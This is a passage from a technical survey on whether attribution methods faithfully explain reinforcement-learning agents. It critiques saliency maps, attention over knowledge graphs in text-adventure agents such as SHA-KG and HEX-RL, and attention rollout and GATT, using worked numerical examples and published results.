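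### Environments with a known cause

A stricter test needs a case in which the right answer is known. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that such cases are rare outside synthetic settings. In a synthetic game, the designer can lock each door at random, independently of everything else in the state, and reward the agent for trying the key only on locked doors. An agent that almost always gets this right must be using the fact that records whether the door is locked, so an attribution that gives this fact no credit is wrong.

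The benchmark's design has to rule out shortcuts. Di Mauro and colleagues built a benchmark in which a network must tell whether two identical house-shaped patterns in a graph are close together or far apart. Every graph has exactly two houses, so counting them doesn't help. The network must also have learned the task. On this benchmark, one type of network averaged 62% accuracy with two layers and 100% with five. The two-layer network isn't reliably using the path between the houses, so a faithful explanation of its output could differ from the designer's answer.

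The designer can also teach an agent a shortcut deliberately, by training it in games like agent B's, and then test the agent in games where the lamp and the door are unrelated. If the agent follows the lamp and ignores the lock, its decision depends on the lamp, and we can check whether the attribution identifies the lamp.

A method that handles these simple examples may fail on harder ones. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built a far more complex test object, a working copy of the Atari 2600 console that exactly matches a reference emulator on 64 games and supplies the gradients that many attribution methods need. Every step from joystick to screen is known, so researchers can compare an attribution for a pixel with how the console actually works. So far the paper has shown this only in a qualitative study of the path from joystick to screen. The comparison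 also tests the method only on the console, and a neural network playing the games would be as opaque as before. Their precedent is a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience tools to a fully understood microprocessor. The tools found structure that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organized.

### Changing the game itself

Fidelity tests change only the agent's input, whereas Atrey, Clary and Jensen changed the game itself in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). Their agents saw pixels, and the study is now mainly of historical interest, but its method also applies to agents with structured states.

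Atrey and colleagues first looked at how researchers were using saliency maps. They found 46 claims about Atari agents in 11 papers from a pool of 90. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The papers reported further experiments for only three of the claims. Some claims were hard to test, such as the one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

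Researchers put claims based on saliency maps into a standard form so they could test them: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then used Toybox, a version of Atari games whose internal state they could edit, and compared three kinds of saliency map before and after each edit.

The first claim came from *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall, and a popular interpretation was that agents learn to aim at such gaps. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when it moves. But the highlight grew weaker when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks one way and stronger when they shifted them the other way. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not preserve the highlight either, which shows that it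 depended heavily on where the gap was.

In the maze game *Amidar*, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Every change affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the highlight on the score hardly changed. None of the reported correlations between the change in reward and the change in the highlight was above 0.29, so the strength of the highlight was of little use for predicting how an altered score would affect the agent's play.

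The last claim was that the *Amidar* agent notices nearby enemies and therefore avoids them, because enemies' saliency seemed to rise as they approached the player. In recorded play, one type of saliency map showed this pattern weakly, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues intervened to move the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13.

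I would not read these results as proof that the maps were wrong about pixels.

If a network responds to gaps only on one side of the screen, a saliency map can correctly show which pixels affect it, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent aims at gaps in general. The study also covered only one training method and two games, and Huber and colleagues note that people had to inspect the maps by hand both to form the claims and to check them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is consistent with the study's title, still describing saliency maps as a mainly exploratory tool for such agents.

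Turning an attribution into a claim about the agent takes less guesswork when the state is structured, because the key and the lock are already labeled in the graph. Suppose an attribution credits the triple (player, has, key) for the agent's attempt to open a door. A researcher can edit the game so that the key lies on the floor, let the game produce the new state, and see whether the agent still tries the door. Deleting the triple might create an impossible state, but this edit won't if the game allows players to drop keys. However, the edit also adds a fact, (key, on, floor), which might itself affect the agent. Atrey and colleagues call an edit that changes more than intended a "fat-hand" intervention. Running another version with no key anywhere helps to separate the effect of the player not having the key from the effect of the key being on the floor.

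In later work on robot teams, Kailas and colleagues tested agents with structured states, but they edited the graph of messages between robots and did not change the task. Repeating the Atari experiments with structured states is now practical because two versions of the games, OCAtari and JAXAtari, describe the screen as objects. Maier and colleagues list both.

### What human studies can and cannot show

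Preference studies, such as the one on HEX-RL, measure only plausibility. Recruiting more participants would not help tell agents A and B apart, because participants see nothing that distinguishes the two.

Comparing an attribution with expert judgement tests whether it resembles human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's. Huber and colleagues describe a study in which Puri and colleagues compared the chess pieces highlighted by saliency maps with the pieces that human experts considered important. If an agent chose a good move for a reason the experts would not consider, a faithful map would match their judgement poorly.

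*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* evaluates explanations mainly against human annotations, on the grounds that reduced graphs make fidelity scores unreliable. This avoids giving the network unfamiliar inputs, but the annotations describe the task, and the network may have learned to solve it in another way. The annotations are a fair standard only when other evidence, such as results from a carefully designed environment, shows that the network uses the annotated cause.

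People can provide better evidence when they have a task with a checkable answer. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps helped participants identify agents that had overfitted to quirks of their training. For the door-opening agent, a study could show participants an attribution, ask what the agent will do once the lamp is gone, and then run the agent to score their answers. If participants predict better than people shown a random attribution, the real one contains accurate information about the policy that people can use. If they don't, the attribution may be wrong, or they may have misread it.

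## Attention over a knowledge graph: from sub-graph totals to single facts

Reading an agent's attention weights takes less extra computation than any other attribution method, because the agent already computes them each time it acts. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) read the attention weights of an agent that plays Box-World, a puzzle set in a 12-by-12-pixel room of coloured keys and locked boxes. Each key works once, on a lock of its own colour. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem, which is the goal. Only one sequence of boxes leads to the gem, and opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable.

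The agent's first layers turn the input image into a grid of cells, and the network treats each cell as an entity. It mixes information between entities with softmax weights, as a graph attention layer does. But Box-World supplies no edges, so every entity can attend to every other, and the network has to learn which pairs to relate.

The trained agent solved more than 98% of levels, while a version with convolutional layers in place of attention solved less than 75%. Zambaldi and colleagues examined the attention weights and found one head in which each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, and another in which each key attended mostly to the agent's own position. To test whether the first pattern was simple colour matching, they repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, and keys still attended to the locks they could open. The agent also solved 97% of levels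 that required a key-lock pairing it had never needed in training, compared with 13% for the version without attention, which suggests that it had learned a general relation between keys and locks.

The weights are less informative about a single action. In a level with dead ends, one key may open two locks, only one of which is on the path to the gem. The head that links keys to locks links this key to both, so some other part of the network must determine which lock the agent walks to.

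### SHA-KG: four sub-graphs and two levels of attention

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied attention to an explicit knowledge graph in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games*. Their agent, SHA-KG, plays games from Jericho, a collection of text adventures written for people. A text-extraction program and a few rules turn each description into triples, which the agent sorts into four sub-graphs:

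- connections between the rooms it has visited
- objects in the current room
- objects in its inventory
- everything that has no link to the player, including facts from earlier in the game

The agent then chooses a command in four steps.

1. A graph network encodes the whole graph as a vector. The agent combines this vector with the current game score to form another, called the query, which helps to set the attention weights in the next step.
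2. Other networks encode the text, which has four parts: the room description, the inventory, the game's reply to the last command, and the last command itself. Each part becomes a list of 100 numbers. At each of the 100 positions, the agent computes four attention weights, one per part, that sum to one. It mixes the parts with these weights and adds the mixture to the query.
3. Four more graph networks encode the sub-graphs as lists of 50 numbers. At each of the 50 positions, the agent computes four weights, one per sub-graph, and adds the weighted mixture to the query from step 2.
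4. From the result, the policy picks a command template, such as "take ___", and then the objects to put in it.

Step 3 is the one that matters for attribution over the graph. Written as a formula, it is

$$v = q + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \odot g_i$$

where q is the query from step 2, g_i is the list of numbers for sub-graph i, α_i is the list of its 50 weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position.

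This gives 200 weights for four sub-graphs, too many to show a reader. Xu and colleagues reduce them to one number per sub-graph by adding each sub-graph's 25 largest weights and applying a softmax to the four sums. In their main example, from the game *ztuu*, the agent enters "lower implement" and gains points. The sub-graph of objects in the room has the highest score, which fits the action. They also highlight three nodes in each sub-graph, but they choose these using different weights, which are inside the graph networks that encode the sub-graphs.

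Using 50 weights per sub-graph helps the agent play, but it makes the agent's attention harder to report because the weights have to be summarized. For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a version with a single weight per sub-graph, which needs no summary. Its learning curves were similar but generally somewhat lower.

### What a total hides

Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent gives each of ten objects one attention weight, and that the weights sum to one. The room contains a chest and seven pieces of furniture, and the player is carrying a sword and a lantern. The agent opens the chest.

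| Sub-graph | Weights | Sum | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room objects | 0.40 and seven of 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.059 | 0.40 |
| Inventory | 0.27 and 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.265 | 0.27 |

The chest has by far the largest weight of any object, but both the sum and the mean favour the inventory. The rule used for SHA-KG would too, because with fewer than 25 objects it adds up all the weights, and the softmax then turns 0.47 and 0.53 into 0.485 and 0.515. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that the agent opened the chest mainly because of what it was carrying.

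The mean also depends on how many low-weight objects are in the room. If we delete the seven pieces of furniture and the other scores stay the same, the remaining weights rise to 0.43, 0.29 and 0.28. The room's mean is now 0.43 and the inventory's is 0.285, so removing objects with almost no weight has reversed which mean is higher. The inventory still has the larger sum. The example shows that we can't identify the object with the large weight from a total. It doesn't show that the chest caused the action, since a large weight may have little effect.

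Xu and colleagues' published logs contain a real example of this. On the first turn of *ztuu*, the room-objects sub-graph has the largest single weight of the four but the smallest score under the 25-largest rule, at 0.165, compared with 0.341 for the sub-graph that includes earlier facts.

The softmax at the end of the rule causes a separate problem. Adding 25 weights multiplies the average gap between two sub-graphs by 25, and the softmax then exponentiates it. If the 25 largest weights average 0.30 in one sub-graph and 0.25 in another, their sums are 7.5 and 6.25, and a softmax over those two gives 0.78 and 0.22. A softmax over the means would give 0.51 and 0.49. The logs show how much this matters in practice. These are the scores of the four text parts on two turns of *zork1*:

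| Turn and rule | Room description | Inventory | Reply | Last command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, mean of 25 largest | 0.342 | 0.169 | 0.316 | 0.172 |
| Turn 1, sum of 25 largest | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| Turn 6, sum of 25 largest | 0.294 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.000 |
| Turn 6, sum of all 100 | 0.932 | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.000 |

On turn 1, the same weights can look like mild interest in all four parts or near-total concentration on one. On turn 6, using 25 weights instead of all 100 changes whether the agent appears to have focused on the game's reply or the room description. The two texts were identical on that turn, so the distinction may be meaningless.

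The sub-graph scores in *zork1* have the opposite problem, because there is hardly any difference between them to magnify. Over the 15 logged turns, every sub-graph scores between 0.237 and 0.262. The widest gap on any turn corresponds to an average difference of about 0.004 per weight. When the agent takes a jewelled egg and earns five points, all four sub-graphs score between 0.248 and 0.251. A figure that marks the highest-scoring sub-graph would still single one out, even when the scores are nearly equal.

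Xu and colleagues tried several rules, including the ten largest weights, the mean and the sum of all weights, and kept the sum of the 25 largest because they found it best interpreted the agent's decisions. That amounts to choosing an explanation by its plausibility. They also retrained the agent with some sub-graphs merged or without historical facts, and the effect on the score varied from game to game. Those experiments show what helps an agent learn, but not which sub-graph a trained agent relied on when it entered a particular command.

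### HEX-RL and the step from weights to triples

Peng and colleagues wanted explanations based on individual facts, and they criticize SHA-KG for averaging attention over large parts of the graph. Their agent, HEX-RL, builds its graph by question answering. It uses almost the same two levels of attention as SHA-KG, first over the parts of the text and then over its own four sub-graphs.

The explanation comes from the second level. For each sub-graph, HEX-RL sums the attention weights over what the paper calls channels, which is meant to give each node one score. It then picks the highest-scoring nodes and their edges, and fills in a sentence template for each triple. For example, (player, has, key) becomes "I have key", and (egg, is, interactable) becomes "egg is interactable".

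This procedure needs a weight for every node, and the paper's equations don't provide one. In the equations, a graph network compresses each sub-graph into a single vector. The attention weights then multiply the entries of that vector, as in SHA-KG. In the explanation step, however, the same symbol stands for an array with one row per node.

Each position in the sub-graph's vector is a sum over all its nodes, so the attention weight on a position can't be read as the weight on a single node. Suppose a sub-graph lists two nodes, the lamp with vector (1, 5) and then the key with vector (3, 1). The network adds them to get (4, 6) and gives the first position an attention weight of 0.2 and the second 0.7. If the later layers simply add the two weighted numbers, the lamp contributes 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.7 to the total and the key contributes 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3. Someone who matched positions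 to nodes would wrongly credit the key, because it is second on the list and the second position has the larger weight. If the key were listed first, they would credit the lamp, even though the network's computation would be the same.

Two other details suggest that the description of the explanation step doesn't match the equations. The paper ranks nodes by the absolute value of their attention, although a softmax never produces a negative number. It also uses m both for the number of sub-graphs and for the channels to add up. If the weights at each position sum to 1 across the sub-graphs, as they do in SHA-KG, adding them over the sub-graphs would give every position a score of 1, so the scores couldn't be used to rank them.

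The appendix gives the layer sizes, including 25 numbers for the graph network's embeddings, but no step that gets from positions to nodes. So the equations support scores for positions and, with all the problems of totals, for sub-graphs, but not for triples. If the program keeps a separate weight for each node, its explanations may mean what the paper claims. If it ranks positions and looks up the nodes with the same numbers, the triples it cites have no particular connection to the action. Two checks on a running agent would show which it does. With a separate weight for each node, adding a node to the graph should add a weight, and shuffling the node list should leave the cited triples unchanged.

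Even correct node weights would cover only some of the ways a fact can affect HEX-RL's choice. The egg can influence the result through the sub-graph attention, and also through the full graph and the text, which both enter the query before that attention. A fourth route comes at the end, when HEX-RL fills in a command template and a mask allows only objects already in its graph. If the egg isn't in the graph, "take egg" is impossible, whatever the attention weights are. SHA-KG has the same restriction.

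The mask can confound tests that check these explanations by removing facts. Deleting the egg's node would reduce the probability of "take egg" to zero, because the mask would then exclude the egg, even if the agent's attention had ignored it completely. To test whether the cited fact influenced the choice through the network, an investigator has to delete it from the network's input and leave the mask unchanged.

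### How well the agents played

Peng and colleagues also wanted to show that an agent can explain itself without playing worse. They compared HEX-RL with four other agents on nine Jericho games. One reads only text. KG-A2C builds a graph with extraction rules, and SHA-KG adds attention over sub-graphs. Q\*BERT, like HEX-RL, builds its graph by question answering, but it has no sub-graph attention. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes. The HEX-RL column is for the version that also earned a reward for discovering new facts.

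| Game (maximum score) | Text only | KG-A2C | SHA-KG | Q\*BERT | HEX-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zork1* (350) | 27 | 34 | 33.6 | 35 | 30.2 |
| *library* (30) | 8.2 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 18 | 13.8 |
| *detective* (360) | 141 | 207.9 | 246.1 | 274 | 276.9 |
| *balances* (51) | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 10.0 |
| *pentari* (70) | 50.4 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 50 | 44.7 |
| *ztuu* (100) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |
| *ludicorp* (150) | 14.4 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 18 | 17.6 |
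| *deephome* (300) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| *temple* (35) | 8 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Average share of maximum | 22.6% | 27.3% | 27.2% | 30.8% | 28.2% |

Q\*BERT is the fairest comparison because its graph is the most similar, and HEX-RL does slightly worse than Q\*BERT on average. By the highest score reached in the same period, HEX-RL beats every agent it was compared with, earning 35.8% of the available points against 34.9% for Q\*BERT and 33.1% for SHA-KG. The SHA-KG figure is doubtful, because on seven of the eight games that both papers cover, the "maximum" listed for SHA-KG matches the *average* that Xu and colleagues had reported. On the eighth, *temple*, the listed maximum of 6.9 is lower than the listed average of 7.9. Overall, HEX-RL played about as well as similar agents of its time.

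These scores are now out of date, although reinforcement learning agents of this kind have improved only modestly on the same games. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports 44 points on *zork1* for each of its two agents, and 280 and 295 on *detective*. Most recent progress has come from language models that play without training on the particular game.

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 25 classic adventures in *TextQuests*, measuring progress by the essential puzzles solved. GPT-5 averaged 37.8%, or 70.0% with the games' official hint booklets. In *Playing With AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.2 completed less than about 10% of *Zork* on average. Newer models do far better when they have enough turns. In *TALES*, GPT-6 Astra earns 24.9% of the available points across 54 Jericho games after 100 steps and 66.9% after 500, and Claude Opus 5.5 earns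 57.0% after 500. These percentages aren't directly comparable with HEX-RL's, because HEX-RL trained for 100,000 steps on each of its nine games.

Some of this success comes from memory. On its first turn in *zork1*, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary included the words "I know the classic walkthrough". An attribution over the facts in the current room could miss this memory entirely. But memory can't explain all of the success. The post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* reports that an agent built on Claude Opus 5 solved a newly written ten-room game with three keys and a rotating room.

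### What 40 people compared

The evidence for HEX-RL's explanations comes from a study of 60 pairs of explanations from *zork1*, *library* and *balances*. Each of the 40 participants read ten pairs, and at least five people judged each pair. For every pair, they picked the explanation that made them more confident the agent had chosen correctly, the one that seemed more human, and the one that better helped them understand the agent's choice. The majority preferred HEX-RL's explanations on all three questions.

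The rival explanations were excerpts from the game's text, selected by attention over words, and some were poor. When the agent used a key in the library, HEX-RL's explanation was "I have key. key is interactable." The rival was "The shelves are nearly bare." The second seems clearly worse, and the result shows that participants preferred short sentences about the right object to badly chosen quotations. The study doesn't show whether naming single triples is better than reporting SHA-KG's totals, because participants never saw those totals. A comparison of the two would need to use the same graph for both.

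Answers to the three questions were also correlated, so the three results are nearly one result. The rank correlation between seeming human and being understandable was 0.89, and the other two correlations were about 0.7. An explanation also scores higher on the first question if it makes people confident, which is a drawback if the agent chose badly.

One example that Peng and colleagues present as a success shows how little these judgements depend on accuracy. In the kitchen in *zork1*, the agent enters "open bottle". HEX-RL's explanation includes "I have bottle", which sounds like a good reason to open it, but the game's text puts the bottle on the kitchen table. The agent's graph may have contained the same mistake.

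Another listed success is "egg is interactable" for the command "take egg". That fact would equally suit opening or throwing the egg, so it can't explain why the agent took it. Most of the listed failures are movements. For "go west" from the rare books room, the explanation is "I am in the Rare Books now." Peng and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in the graph and to actions whose reasons don't correspond to any fact in it.

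Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a removal test, so only the attention weights support the claim that the cited facts influenced the action most.

### Actions whose purpose comes later

A fact in the current state may not be enough to explain an action whose benefit comes much later. In *zork1*, the player has to pick up a lamp early on, but gets no reward for it and doesn't need it until reaching a dark area. Long gaps between rewards are common in these games. According to *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (2025), which uses the same nine games, a full solution of *zork1* takes 396 steps, with up to 51 steps between rewards.

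HEX-RL therefore produces a second kind of explanation, which links an action to later steps in the game. After training, the agent plays 300 more games and records every step. To explain a step A, such as "take egg", HEX-RL applies three filters to these records to find later steps B that A made possible.

The first filter counts how often steps occur in the same game. It computes

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\, C(A)}{C(B)}$$

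where C(A) and C(B) are the numbers of times that each step occurs. This is the share of games containing B that also contain A, if each step happens at most once per game. The filter keeps later steps for which the share is above 0.5. In the paper's example, A is "take egg" and B is "open egg". Every game in which the agent opened the egg was also one in which it took the egg, so P(A|B) = 1, and "open egg" becomes the reason for taking it.

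The second filter uses a language model trained on transcripts of people playing text games. The model receives the situation and command at step A and the situation at step B, and generates 20 commands. If the agent's command at B is among them, the filter keeps the step. Peng and colleagues hoped this would favour links that a human player would find natural.

The third filter keeps a step if it earned a reward, if the agent's value estimate there was far from zero, or if it has something in common with the step it is compared with. The two commands can mention the same object, the two graphs can share an entity, or the two steps can happen in the same place. Some of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, if the comparison uses the full graph, which accumulates facts throughout the game, almost any two steps will share an entity.

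People rated the resulting explanations on a five-point scale. The longer-range explanations did about as well as the step-by-step ones on four of the five statements, and significantly better on whether participants could understand the agent's actions given its goal. In separate comparisons, participants preferred explanations made with the first two filters to those made with only the first on confidence and understandability, and they preferred all three filters to two on every question. These ratings, like the study of single facts, measure plausibility.

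The method failed when there were many ways to reach the same point. In one game of *zork1*, the agent wandered through the forest and around the house before opening a window, but the explanation for reaching the window contained only the step of opening it. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the first filter and conclude that explanations get worse as a game offers more paths to the same point.

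That failure follows from the formula. Suppose three routes lead to the window and the agent takes each in a third of its games. For any one route, P(A|B) is about 0.33, which is below the threshold, so the filter rejects all three, even though the agent must take one of them to open the window. Methods that remove one fact at a time had the same problem with the brass key and the iron key.

The opposite error is also possible, because P(A|B) = 1 doesn't show that B depends on A. Suppose the agent opens the egg 120 times in 300 recorded games, always after the three steps below.

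| Earlier step A | Games with A | Games with A and "open egg" | P(A given "open egg") | P(A) overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take egg | 150 | 120 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Examine nest | 150 | 120 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Open mailbox | 300 | 120 | 1 | 1 |

The agent opens the mailbox in every game, so the mailbox would get a probability of 1 for any later step. Such coincidences are likely because a trained agent repeats itself a lot. Comparing the last two columns reveals this coincidence, since the probability of opening the mailbox is the same whether or not the agent opens the egg. The comparison doesn't help with the nest if the agent examines it whenever it climbs the tree. Examining the nest then gets the same numbers as taking the egg, although a player can open the egg without examining the nest.

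The published examples include a likely case of this. In *balances*, the agent's goal is to examine a pile of oats in a valley. The explanation lists examining a spell book and searching some furniture, which turned up a box and earned five points. But the agent reached the pile by walking north from the hut, and nothing in the transcript suggests that either step was needed.

Because software can replay these games, an investigator can test this directly by restarting from a recorded game, blocking the earlier command, and trying the later one. If the egg still opens after the agent skips the nest, examining the nest was only a habit. For the window, the investigator would have to block all the routes at once.

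Even when the game has a real dependence of this sort, the agent may have acted for some other reason. In *zork1*, taking the egg earns five points immediately. That reward alone could have taught the agent to take the egg, whether or not it ever opened it.

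## What attention weights leave out

Even if HEX-RL's program keeps a separate attention weight for every fact, the fact with the largest weight could have no influence on the action. A weight only sets how much of a fact's vector goes into a sum. The fact's influence also depends on what the vector contains and what the rest of the network does with the sum.

### The content behind a weight

Suppose an agent has one attention layer and sees the usual three facts. Each fact has a number, which we'll call its content, for the action "unlock door". The agent multiplies each fact's content by its attention weight and adds up the results to get the action's score, which goes into the policy's softmax.

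| Fact | Weight | Content for "unlock door" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (lamp, in, hall) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| (player, has, key) | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
| (door, is, locked) | 0.10 | 6 | 0.6 |

The lamp gets most of the attention but contributes nothing to the score of 1.6. The key contributes the most, although its attention weight is less than a third of the lamp's.

The contributions don't give the effect of deleting a fact either, because the softmax then raises the remaining weights. Without the lamp, the weights of the key and the lock become 0.667 and 0.333, and the score of "unlock door" rises from 1.6 to 5.33. In general, let s be the score, α_j the weight of fact j and c_j its content. Without fact j, the other terms add up to s − α_j c_j, and dividing by 1 − α_j makes their weights sum to one again. The score therefore falls by

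$$s - \frac{s - \alpha_j c_j}{1 - \alpha_j} = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j}\,(c_j - s)$$

Deleting the key lowers the score by 0.85, deleting the lock lowers it by 0.49, and deleting the lamp raises it by 3.73. Since the weights sum to one, the score s is the weighted average of the contents. Deleting a fact therefore changes the score only if the fact's content differs from that average. If all the facts have similar contents, deleting even one with a very large weight barely changes the score.

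People often read weights as importance without checking the contents. In a survey, Saulières describes a study by Wang and Wang of an agent with non-visual inputs. The agent's position features had larger weights than its velocity features throughout an episode, which Saulières takes to mean that position mattered more to the choice of action. That may be true, but a velocity feature with a small weight and a large content could matter just as much.

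### Sign, and the other actions

A softmax never produces a negative weight, so a weight can't show that a fact counted against an action. Suppose the contents for "take lamp" are 2 for the lamp, −1 for the key and 0 for the lock. With the weights above, the contributions are 1.4, −0.2 and 0, and the score is 1.2. If the only other action is unlocking the door, the agent unlocks the door with probability 0.60 and takes the lamp with probability 0.40. The weights are the same for both actions, although the lamp supports only taking the lamp, and the key supports unlocking the door and opposes taking the lamp.

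If the agent also computes its value estimate from this sum, the same weights affect both the estimate and the action. Some agents avoid this problem. *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (2025) uses graph attention for both its policy and its value estimate, but trains them as separate networks. The policy network's weights are the relevant ones for explaining that agent's action, but they still come from two stacked layers, the first with four heads.

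Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the largest attention weight lowered the model's confidence in its answer. They tested models that classify text or answer questions about images, removing that input from each example and checking whether the model became more confident in its original answer. It did in 31% of cases for restaurant and business reviews, 28% for news topics and 40% for questions about images.

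They then multiplied each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as the weight changes. That reduced the errors to 2%, 3% and 6%. In our example, the gradient of the action's score is the fact's content, so the product is the contribution in the table. The product can be positive or negative, but it is still 0 for the lamp, because the gradient is calculated with the other weights held fixed, and deleting the lamp changes them.

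Four standard measures of faithfulness failed to detect the sign errors that Liu and colleagues found. Explanations with the right and the wrong sign got similar scores, partly because those measures usually test many inputs at once. The errors were more common in models with more layers.

### Routes around the attention

HEX-RL, the agent of Peng and colleagues, adds its weighted sub-graphs to a query that already contains information from the text and the full graph. Because the weights don't apply to the query, they can be irrelevant to the choice. With the contents above, the lamp gives "take lamp" a 2-point lead over "unlock door", and the key and the lock each give "unlock door" a 6-point lead. Depending on the weights, the attention term therefore gives "unlock door" a lead of between −2 and 6. If the query alone gives it a lead of 3, the total lead is between 1 and 9, so the agent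 prefers to unlock the door under any weights.

Most transformers have such a bypass too, called a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through a graph one node at a time. After training with Q-learning, a one-layer model gave more than 95% of its attention, on average, to the target node. But the right next step depends on the current node as well as the target, and the paper concludes that the model uses both. The current node gets little of the attention, so its influence probably comes mostly through the bypass.

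*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) describes a newer design, a graph attention network that plans over a graph of states and actions. Besides learned importance, its attention scores include a term for how often an action has led to each next state. A next state can therefore have a large weight mainly because it is likely, even if it makes little difference to the plan. The network also repeats the same attention layer several times, with residual updates after each pass, and can run for more passes in use than in training. The number of weights to interpret therefore depends on how many passes it runs.

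### Following a path through two layers

Stacked layers create a problem even without a bypass. Suppose information from node w reaches node v through node u. If the edge from w to u has weight 0.9 in the first layer and the edge from u to v has weight 0.1 in the second, the path carries 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of w's message to v.

A common shortcut is to average each edge's attention weights over the layers. If edge w–u has a weight of 0.9 in both layers and edge u–v has a weight of 0.1 in both, the averages are also 0.9 and 0.1. Edge w–u then looks nine times as important as u–v, although all information that passes from w to v through u has to cross both edges.

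Transformer researchers have a method for this called attention rollout. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives its formula as

$$\tilde A = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

where A^(ℓ) is the matrix of weights in layer ℓ and I is the identity matrix, which stands for the bypass. Rollout assumes that half of each node's information takes the bypass and half goes through the attention. The path from w to v then gets 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225. The real split may be quite different, and the weights don't reveal it.

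Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a version for graph networks, called GATT, in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*. GATT scores edges by tracing the network's computation backwards from a target node, which is the root of a tree. The root's children are the nodes that send it messages in the last layer, their children are the nodes that send them messages in the layer before, and so on. The same edge can appear in this tree several times. For each appearance, GATT multiplies the edge's attention weight by all the weights between it and the root, then adds up the products.

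In one of their examples, the edge from node 40 to node 27 appears twice in the tree for node 27. In the last layer it has weight 0.25 and leads straight to the root. In the first layer it has weight 0.9, but the message must then pass through node 27's link to itself, which has weight 0.25. The edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. For an edge from i to j and a target v, the general formula is

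$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A(L)\cdots A(m+1)\big]_{vj}\,\big[A(m)\big]_{ji}$$

For the last layer, the product in the first bracket is empty and counts as the identity matrix.

Shin and colleagues tested GATT on classifiers for seven real-world graphs, mostly of papers or web pages. They picked 100 target nodes in each graph, weakened one edge at a time, and compared the drop in the network's confidence with the edge's score. The table gives the correlations for two-layer networks.

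| Network and score | Cora dataset | Range over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph attention, GATT | 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Original graph attention, layer average | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| GATv2, GATT | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| GATv2, layer average | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

GATT does far better than averaging for the original layer. For GATv2, the layer in the network-defence agent, both methods have low correlations, perhaps partly because of how the test weakened edges. It set an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which reduces the edge's weight if the score was positive but increases it if the score was negative, and GATv2 can produce strongly negative scores. GATT still predicted well which edges would change a GATv2 network's answer when altered. On Cora it scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for the layer average.

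Another test used an artificial task in which an infection spreads through a graph, so the right explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. On the same scale, GATT scored 0.998 for the original layer and 0.863 for GATv2, while averaging scored 0.879 and 0.472. Much of GATT's performance comes from multiplying weights along the path. On Cora with three layers, adding up an edge's weights without multiplying them by the later ones lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.64.

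The test on real graphs somewhat favours GATT, because the test changes the attention scores that GATT is calculated from. GATT also uses only attention weights, so it doesn't capture content or sign. In the one-layer lamp example, GATT would still rank the lamp first.

### Other weights, same prediction

Natural language researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their networks read a text in both directions with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words one after another. The LSTM gave each word a vector that also reflected the words around it. An attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a final layer made the prediction.

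"Attention is not Explanation" first compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient of the output and the change in the output after deleting the word. It uses Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the paper's tasks, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for deletion. When a simple layer that processed each word separately replaced the LSTM, the correlation with gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84.

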